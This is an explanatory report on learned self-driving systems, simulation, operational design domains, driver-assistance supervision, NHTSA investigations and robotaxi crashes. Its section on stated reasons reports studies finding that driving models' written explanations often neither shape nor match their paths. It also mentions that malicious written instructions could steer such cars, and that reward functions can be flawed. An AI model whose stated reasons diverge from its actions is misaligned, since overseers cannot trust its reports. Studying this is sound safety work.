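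Developers use simulation because a half-trained network's mistakes would be dangerous on public roads. In an open-loop simulation, the software receives a recording of a drive, and the other cars move as they did in the recording regardless of what the software does. Waymo considers this insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the car, so braking late changes what happens next. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving network trained this way, in simulators built from real driving data.

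Closed-loop simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible, so the network can be trained without an expert's answer for every situation. However, the reward function may have the flaws that Knox and colleagues found.

Waymo adds a slower feedback loop based on real trips. As Waymo describes it, software called the Critic flags poor driving by the fleet, then Waymo generates better alternatives as training data and tests the retrained software in simulation before releasing it. Like DAgger, this provides corrections for situations the software itself got into. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those drivers did.

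### From separate modules to joint training

Networks that steer directly from camera images are older than the robotaxi industry. In the late 1980s, a small network called ALVINN steered a test van at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA published a larger network that also steered from camera images. They trained it partly on artificially shifted images to give it examples of returning to the middle of the lane.

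Most developers of driverless cars nevertheless kept separate modules. One drawback, according to *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is that engineers design the connections between modules for particular scenarios, so information that matters in an unfamiliar scene may not get through. For example, a perception module might pass on a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is waving the car back.

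UniAD, which Hu and colleagues published in 2023, fell between modular and end-to-end designs. It kept recognisable stages for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but trained them together with planning as the goal. Joint training measures the error in the final path and adjusts every earlier stage to reduce it. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, described this process in a post quoted by Teslarati, writing that "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A perception stage trained alone might give equal weight to a parked car in a side street and a cyclist directly ahead. Joint training gives the cyclist more weight because a mistake about the cyclist changes the path.

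### Current designs

Waymo's research model EMMA treats driving almost entirely as a language task. It takes video from cameras around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. A version of Gemini then writes the coordinates of the future path. Training requires only recordings of where the car went next, with no human labels. EMMA set a record on one public planning benchmark, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it could not use lidar or radar and needed more computation than conventional models.

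The model in Waymo's cars keeps part of this idea. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, it can signal the car to turn around or take another route, even if the next lane is clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to produce the car's path, predictions for other road users and a map. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow and too weak at spatial judgement to control a car, so it uses them for hints. One of its examples is a police officer giving hand signals at a collision. The invented city specification had no row for this condition.

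Waymo trains the model jointly but also has it output objects and road features that other software can check. The car's separate validation layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It is unclear how independent this check is, because Waymo calls the layer AI-based and says the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. If the model's first stage or the sensors miss a barrier, both the path and the check could be wrong.

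Tesla goes further towards a single network. In a June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described a network that reduces roughly two billion input tokens to two output tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. The hard part is learning which inputs matter, so that the car brakes for a child but not for a shaking branch. Two chips in each car run copies of the network and cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but copies of one network will tend to make the same mistake about the same scene. Most Teslas still need a human driver to supervise. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European regulators, describes the network as imitating safe human driving and argues that the way the network chooses a path is incompatible with traditional rule-based regulation.

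Wayve, a British developer, sells driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees with a simple description of the company's system as sensor inputs, motion output and a very large network in between. Wayve wants one model to drive many kinds of car with different sensors.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce text and actions. One component briefly explains the driving decision, such as moving over because a truck has stopped. Another produces a path as a series of accelerations and curves that a car can physically follow. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compared the first version with a model that output only a path. The reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases, and in simulation it left the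 road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and runs in data centres. Developers use it as a "teacher" whose outputs train a smaller "student" model for the car. Waymo also uses this process, called distillation. NVIDIA (2026) expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

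| System | Inputs | Driving output | Training data | Separate safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Cameras, route command, past positions | Path, as text | Gemini's broad data, then driving logs | None; a research model |
| Waymo's current model | Cameras, lidar, radar, text, past movement | Path | Human and driverless trips, simulation, and Gemini's knowledge through one component | Validation layer on the car |
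| Tesla's network | Cameras, maps, navigation, vehicle motion, audio | Steering and acceleration | Recordings from Tesla's fleet | Copy on a second chip; a human driver in the supervised version |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Cameras, text, past movement | Path for 6.4 seconds, with reasons | About 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written reasons | NVIDIA's Halos safety system, a separate product |

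The designs differ less than the companies' arguments suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's use of Gemini resembles how Tesla and Wayve describe their systems. The main differences are the sensors and what checks the path.

### A general model inside an agent that only drives

The range of tasks an agent can perform depends on its inputs and controls as well as on what its models have learned. Part of a Waymo car's software comes from Gemini, which can draft a contract or explain a poem, but the car can do neither because Waymo has connected that part only to driving. The Gemini-derived part receives road scenes, and its output helps a decoder choose a path. A broadly trained model can therefore make a robotaxi more capable by improving how it handles unusual scenes, but the robotaxi is still a narrow agent.

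The word "generalist" can obscure this difference. Hwang and colleagues call one version of EMMA a generalist because it performs several driving tasks, such as detecting objects, mapping lanes and detecting temporary road blockages.

Tesla's Elluswamy described cars, humanoid robots and a program that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard as different forms of the same thing, and said that much of the work on driving transfers to the other two. The car's network is limited to driving because it controls only steering and acceleration. A company that wanted a broader agent could start with similar technology and connect it to more controls.

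Narrow outputs can still be unsafe, since a bad path can kill someone. Language also adds a new way to influence the path. Tesla's network can accept custom prompts, and Alpamayo 1.5 can follow written navigation instructions. A mistaken or malicious instruction could make such a car drive badly, but could not make it do anything other than drive.

### World models and generated rare events

A driving network turns a scene into an action, and a driving world model takes a scene and an action and generates the next scene. Alternating between the two creates a closed-loop simulation. In an example from Elluswamy, a Tesla passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Engineers replayed the scene with newer software, which left the pedestrian more room.

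Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate scenes that its fleet has never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road, as both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or make the car take a different action, for instance to see whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first.

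A failure in a realistic generated scene is useful evidence because it gives engineers a specific problem to fix. Success is weaker evidence because software that handles a generated flood may still be unable to handle a real one, particularly if nobody has compared the generated lidar readings with readings from real floodwater. Generating flood scenes also does not ensure that the software has learned to avoid floods. Waymo's February 2026 examples included a flooded suburban street, and the recall over flooded roads followed three months later.

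*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that generate driving video often struggle with plausible behaviour and physics, and that errors become more common in longer simulations. Newer models such as Genie 3 may do better. The driving network and the world model can also share a gap in their data. Elluswamy presented Tesla's ability to train both on the same dataset as an advantage, but the network may then be unprepared for a danger missing from the recordings, and the simulated tests may not include it. Waymo's use of outside video reduces this risk.

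Generated events also do not reveal how often the real ones happen. For each type of event:

crashes per mile = events per mile × probability of a crash in each event

Suppose a car crashes in 1% of generated encounters with a wrong-way driver. If such encounters occur once every 10 million miles, they cause one crash per billion miles. If they occur once every 100,000 miles, they cause one crash per 10 million miles. Simulation can estimate the 1% crash rate, but estimating how often the encounters occur requires data from real roads.

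TeraSim, a traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, addresses this by adding dangerous behaviour, such as a driver failing to yield, to a model of ordinary traffic based on real driving data. It uses crash statistics to set how often each kind of dangerous behaviour should occur. Sun and colleagues report that concentrating on dangerous moments makes crash-rate estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, 10 million miles of ordinary driving would shrink to between 100 and 10,000 miles. The estimate still depends on the list of dangers and their frequencies, so it doesn't account for any danger left off the list.

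### Driving in a new city without local examples

If learned software can adapt to unfamiliar streets, companies might expand their operational design domains much faster. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested such adaptation in simulation in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). They trained a network by behaviour cloning on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, then adapted it to Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

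For the adaptation, the researchers used Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of people driving there. They generated 25,600 starting situations and let copies of the network drive all the cars, an approach called self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. An extra penalty discouraged the network from departing too far from the Boston drivers' habits. Training took 72 hours of computing time on an NVIDIA A100 chip.

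| Driving method, tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston network, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Behaviour cloning on 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| Boston network after self-play on Singapore maps | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Actions taken from recorded Singapore drivers | 88% | 0.81 |

The ranges cover several saved versions of the network, some of which were slightly less realistic but succeeded more often. The map was important, since self-play on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of scenes to 0.9%, while collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

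This is a large improvement, but 0.7% of nine-second scenes is still about one such failure every 21 minutes. The reward also penalizes crashes only lightly. By the test Knox and colleagues used, if a parked car earns nothing and a crash ends the trip, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked even when up to 57% of trips end in a crash. The network drove far more safely than that, perhaps partly because of the penalty that kept it close to human habits. When the researchers trained a network without human examples, it almost always reached its goal but drove less like a human.

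The network received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so the experiment did not test whether cameras could recognise Singapore's signs or work in its rain. Wang and colleagues note that maps can omit kerbside parking and do not show local driving customs. They present the method as a cheaper way to adapt software, not as evidence that a car is ready for the new city. A company would still have to design and test the whole system for Singapore before adding the city to its ODD.

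Experience with larger models is similar. Wang and colleagues cite Wayve's finding that these models can drive in new cities that resemble their training data but still need local recordings for cities with very different traffic.

### Whether learning widens the domain or hides its edge

Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that driving involves too many small judgements to write down. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla moves into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a huge puddle. A rule against using that lane would usually be right, but an engineer would have to foresee every exception. Elluswamy also said that Tesla's software had no training data from China when it was first released to customers there, yet it handled the country's narrow mountain roads. These examples show that the network can handle situations nobody programmed, but they don't show how often it fails in them.

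Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, agrees that large models help. But in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he said that purely end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale, and that even the best models still hallucinate. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

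Both arguments can be right, because a system can handle more conditions without anyone knowing where that ability ends. A planner with fixed limits may find no acceptable path and stop, which at least reveals a problem. A network that always outputs a path gives no such signal unless its developers add one. Its training data does not mark the limits of its ability either, since the network may handle an unfamiliar animal well and then misread an ordinary-looking street. Using photographs taken mostly by day, Ünal and colleagues found that vision-language models cannot yet recognise these limits reliably.

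Retraining can also change which conditions a system can handle. An update that improves driving near roadworks might make it worse in rain, and California does not require new permission for a software update. Elluswamy argues that training one large model on all the data avoids improving one behavior at the expense of another, although he adds that developers still need good tests to catch this problem.

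The safest use of the extra ability is probably as a margin for unexpected conditions. A company could keep snow outside its written domain even if the network often drives well in it. If it snowed unexpectedly, the car would have a better chance of reaching a safe place to stop. The company could add snow to the domain later, once tests had measured how often the car fails in it.

### Whether stated reasons match actions

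Written explanations of a driving model's decisions might make its limits easier to find. If a car stops for the wrong reason, the explanation could expose the weakness before it causes a crash. NVIDIA plans to use Alpamayo's written reasons in safety validation, and Elluswamy described checking whether the model had recognized that a road was blocked. Such checks work only if the reasons influence the car's path, or at least describe it accurately.

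EMMA planned better when it was trained to write reasons, but Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between writing them before and after the path. They propose producing the path first and skipping the reasons when time is short. This early result suggests that the benefit comes mostly from training on reasons, and much less from using them while driving.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between reasoning and action in four models. They replaced each model's reason with a wrong one, such as moving left instead of right, left the images unchanged, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

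In AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the reason had on average only 3% as much effect as blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16% as much effect as blanking them, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to meaning, but even its largest response was 19%, an average shift of 0.64 metres compared with 3.28 metres with the cameras blanked.

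A small response to the text can be safe. If the text wrongly mentions a pedestrian on a clear road, a good driving system should rely mainly on its cameras. But a stated reason that has little influence on the path is poor evidence of why the car took that path.

The researchers also checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its reasons. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of the 202 scenes on one dataset where its reasons gave a direction. Its reasons usually described its path correctly, even though changing them had little effect. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This comparison may understate how well Alpamayo's reasons match its paths, because they often concern small movements within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car can move slightly left in its lane and still end up to the right of where it started.

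In another test, the researchers erased from the images an object that the model had cited as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that they depend on what the cameras show. However, the new path did not always match the new reason.

Training can strengthen the link between a model's written reasons and its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency between the two by 37%. Of the two Alpamayo models that Manalu and colleagues tested, the one trained with reinforcement learning responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but it was no better at driving in the direction it stated. A developer who wants to use written reasons as safety evidence would have to run tests like these on the smaller model in the car, because distillation may preserve the larger model's explanations better than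 the link between those explanations and its driving.

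## Driver-assistance systems, whose limits the human must keep

Someone has to notice when a car reaches the limits of its driving software, even if those limits are hard to find. In a car with a driver-assistance system, that is the driver's job for the whole trip.

The best-known Level 2 system is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets and motorways. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla states in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

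### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

A Level 2 feature also has an operational design domain, but SAE leaves the driver to decide whether conditions are suitable. From Level 3 upward, the system should switch on only inside its domain.

Tesla's owner's manual limited Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of the company's older Autopilot, to controlled-access highways, which have no crossings or pedestrians. But the car let drivers activate it on many other roads as long as it could detect the lane markings, so drivers had to observe the limit themselves.

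| System | Stated domain | What the software enforces | Who must notice an ODD exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autosteer, before its 2023 recall | Controlled-access highways | Little beyond visible lane markings and occasional pressure on the wheel | Driver |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Wherever Tesla offers it | The country, and the driver's attention | Driver, with some warnings |
| General Motors' Super Cruise | Mapped highways | The map, and the driver's attention | Driver, except for leaving the map |
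| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (Level 3) | Slow or moderate motorway traffic in suitable weather | All of these | The car, which then calls the driver |
| Tesla Robotaxi, where driverless | Parts of certain cities | The service area | The car |

Restricting a system to mapped roads prevents one kind of misuse, but a car can still meet something it can't handle on a permitted road. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, which also works only on mapped highways, hit a stationary car on an interstate in San Antonio, killing that car's driver. Stopped vehicles are a recurring problem for these systems. NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

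### Autopilot outside its domain

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla on Autopilot drove under its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The road had crossings, so it was outside the operational design domain described in the manual. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total.

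In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

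In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and again the driver died. Tesla told the NTSB that domain limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. That is a fair reading of SAE's division of roles, but it doesn't address the board's concern that drivers would predictably misjudge where to use the system and that a car with a map could often stop them.

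A federal jury in Miami rejected a similar defence in August 2025, finding Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, run through a T-junction and killed a woman standing beyond it.

### The December 2023 recall

NHTSA opened its main Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three groups:

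- in 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond
- in 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet
- in 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer

NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part.

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on other roads, so they still had to observe the manual's limit themselves. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing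 crashes in updated cars and how easily drivers could reverse part of the change.

### FSD in fog, dust and low sun

Weather limits are harder to enforce than location limits because the car has to measure the weather. FSD relies on cameras alone because Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. At the same time, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This is a kind of ODD monitor, but it relies on the driver to respond instead of stopping the car automatically.

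NHTSA began investigating that system on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. By then the case covered nine crashes and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The crashes had killed one person, a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023, and injured another. The agency was also looking at six more recent incidents.

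NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had not detected the problem or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

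NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, contains 24 sets of questions, with answers due on 12 August. It covers warnings as well as cameras. NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether this had made real ones easier to miss. Any monitor faces this trade-off, but at Level 2 frequent false alarms do further harm because they can teach drivers to ignore the true ones.

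The investigation seems to have still been open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a machine-written news summary, described it as under way.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by FSD, such as running red lights. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). FSD's stated domain includes red lights, so here the driver has to catch the system's errors rather than notice that the car has left its ODD.

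Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from the individual reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in heavily redacted federal filings. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's data also showed driver assistance was active when a car crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. Neither finding shows that the software caused a crash.

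### Why people supervise badly

Watching for rare events is tiring, and performance drops quickly. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not fully solve the problem. In a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a car that steered and kept its distance reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The lead vehicle then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, which the automation did not respond to. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes forward and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed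 while looking at the object, apparently expecting the car to deal with it.

This matters for driver monitoring, which measures gaze or hand position because it cannot measure what the driver expects the car to do. A test track is safer than a public road, and some drivers may have trusted the researchers not to endanger them, so the figure may not apply to public roads. But half an hour of good performance by the system was enough to produce the effect, and many FSD owners have experienced months of good performance.

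Drivers can also be wrong about which mode is active. On a Tesla, turning the wheel firmly enough used to switch off Autosteer while leaving cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but no longer steered itself. The 111 crashes after inadvertent disengagement fit this pattern. Drivers misunderstand their role too. In a 2022 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving. Super Cruise had stricter limits on where it could be used, but its users had evidently not learned from those limits which tasks remained theirs.

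Drivers also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph in non-emergency conditions, sometimes while they were reading. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Better software can make all of this worse. Suppose an FSD-like system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of them:

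miles per crash = miles per error ÷ share of errors missed = 1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000

In a hypothetical example, a driver-assistance system makes an error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of them. If each missed error causes a crash, there is a crash every 100,000 miles. An update then reduces errors to one every 10,000 miles. If the driver stays just as alert, crashes become ten times rarer. If the driver relaxes and misses 5% of errors, there is a crash every 200,000 miles, and most of the improvement is lost. If the driver misses 20%, there is a crash every 50,000 miles, which is twice as many as before the update. A developer therefore cannot infer safety from the software's error rate alone.

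### Level 3 and the ten-second handover

Level 3 systems let the driver stop watching the road, but only within a much narrower domain. In 2021, Honda leased 100 cars in Japan with the first such system. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later offered it in Nevada and California at up to 40 mph. The German authorities raised the limit to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. The car itself checks the road, speed, weather and traffic, and the system will not switch on unless they are suitable.

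When Drive Pilot is about to leave its domain, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving for about ten seconds. If nobody responds, it brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. UN Regulation 157 requires roughly this sequence. At 95 km/h, the car travels 264 metres in those ten seconds.

A timed handover therefore suits exits from the operational design domain that the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway section. If the car first detects a closed lane 150 metres ahead, it has to brake without waiting for the driver. Ten seconds would also have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, so the automatic stop is essential.

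The narrow domain seems to have made Drive Pilot hard to sell. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class introduced in January 2026, a decision the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* attributed to weak demand and high costs. The company focused instead on a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Customers apparently had little use for a feature that let them look away only in slow or moderate motorway traffic, and preferred one that does more of the driving while they watch.

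### Tesla's move to a robotaxi service

Tesla has tried to move from Level 2 to driverless service by removing the human supervisor in stages. It launched Robotaxi in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. The next month, chief executive Elon Musk predicted autonomous rides for "about half the population of the US" by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026).

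Tesla began removing in-car monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, but most rides still had one for months afterwards. Only 380,000 of the 2.5 million paid miles driven by July were without a monitor, and service was often limited to outlying areas, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driverless.

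In July, Tesla listed six metropolitan areas where it was expanding unsupervised rides: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In a seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver still supervises FSD. Removing the supervisor shrank the domain from anywhere in the United States to parts of six cities. Loynds (2026) notes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla once gave its driverless cars in Austin an 11 pm curfew, though it now runs the service around the clock.

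On 3 September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to its Austin service. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified the vehicle (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began reviewing a petition, with three video links as support, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no related crashes.

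### The robotaxi crash reports

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 reported crashes involving the company's robotaxis between July 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 19 happened with a safety monitor and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, ran at three a month through July, then rose to nine in August and fell to six in September. One of them put someone in hospital.

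Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that on 22 July Tesla's AI chief had cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Both accounts can be true only if none of the driverless crashes by then counted as notable. Many reported crashes are trivial. Loynds describes one in which a car hit a pothole at 5 mph and another in which a car hit a Cybercab from behind.

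Mileage grew faster than crashes did, so the August jump does not support Motorhead's view that the service was getting less safe. According to 苏, the driverless total reached nearly two million miles at the end of September, about eight times the figure three months earlier. That implies about one crash every 40,000 miles up to the end of June (six crashes in roughly 250,000 miles) and one every 97,000 miles over the next three months (18 crashes in about 1.75 million miles). Six crashes are too few to establish that safety improved.

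In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving the car, which in four cases had already stopped or could not proceed by itself. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is unavoidable because companies don't file crash reports for takeovers that go well. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote employee driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Some of Tesla's cars therefore still rely on a human when they get stuck, though that person no longer has to watch continuously.

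### The argument over a wide domain

Tesla argues that a system useful everywhere is worth more than one that works "on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions", a phrase from a Tesla post that NHTSA quotes. It also argues that a huge fleet encounters rare situations that a small one never would, that a computer does not get sleepy, and that drivers who use FSD are safer than those who don't. In April 2025, it told investors that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem of glare. A supervising driver who catches an error can prevent a crash, and the error can then be used as a training example.

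Critics object mainly to what Tesla tells drivers. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". When asked whether a driver could text while using it, he replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. A promotional video showed someone making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading.

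Tesla is right that a wide domain gives owners more help and its engineers more data. Its case is weakest where it relies on the driver to supervise. The rarer errors become, the less prepared the driver is for the next one, and a driver who believes that FSD works in all conditions has no reason to take over when fog comes down. A supervised system could keep its wide domain and still enforce some limits itself, for example by slowing down when the cameras lose range and refusing to start in thick fog. Tesla has begun to do some of this. Its November 2026 release adjusted speed in bad weather, according to 试驾备忘录.

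How much that helps depends on whether owners know what they still have to do. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any research it has on how accurately customers understand what FSD can do in poor visibility.

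## What failures at the edge of the domain reveal

When driver-assistance software misreads a closed lane, the driver may still catch the mistake. A driverless robotaxi has no one at the wheel, so its failures show more clearly where its abilities end. These failures fall into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed exit | Conditions no longer match the ODD, and the car drives on as if they did | A car passes a ramp closure sign without recognising it |
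| Gap inside the domain | The declared ODD includes a situation that the car cannot handle | A car cannot make sense of a pedestrian who crosses away from a crossing |
| Moved edge | Something in the world changes, so a road that was inside the ODD no longer is | Rain floods a road that was dry an hour earlier |
| Narrow fix | The developer corrects the reported failure, and a close relative of it follows | A fix for hand signals at junctions does nothing for a police roadblock on a freeway |

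One event can belong to several of these categories. Whether it counts as an exit or a gap also depends on how the developer defined the ODD. A car that drives into floodwater has left its domain if the ODD excludes floodwater, but the same event is a gap if the ODD allows every road in all weather. A company that declares a very broad domain, as Waymo did with "all roadway types", therefore turns most of its exits into gaps. Better detection of the domain's edge helps with exits, but fixing a gap requires better driving or a smaller domain.

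Waymo responded to a failure on a flooded road by narrowing the domain in which its cars could drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. These restrictions covered all 3,791 cars in the May 2026 recall, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report.

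### The pedestrian in Tempe

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an early and well-documented example of a gap inside an operational design domain. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel.

According to the NTSB's reconstruction, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, and returned to "other" at 1.5 seconds, when it planned to steer around her. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to steer around her. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres to avoid violent reactions to false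 alarms. The car therefore began its emergency response 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit her at about 39 mph.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

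The sensors had given enough warning for the car to stop. At 44 mph, it covered about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds, and gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 65 metres. Uber's list of test conditions could have mentioned pedestrians without revealing the problem, which was a wrong assumption about where pedestrians walk.

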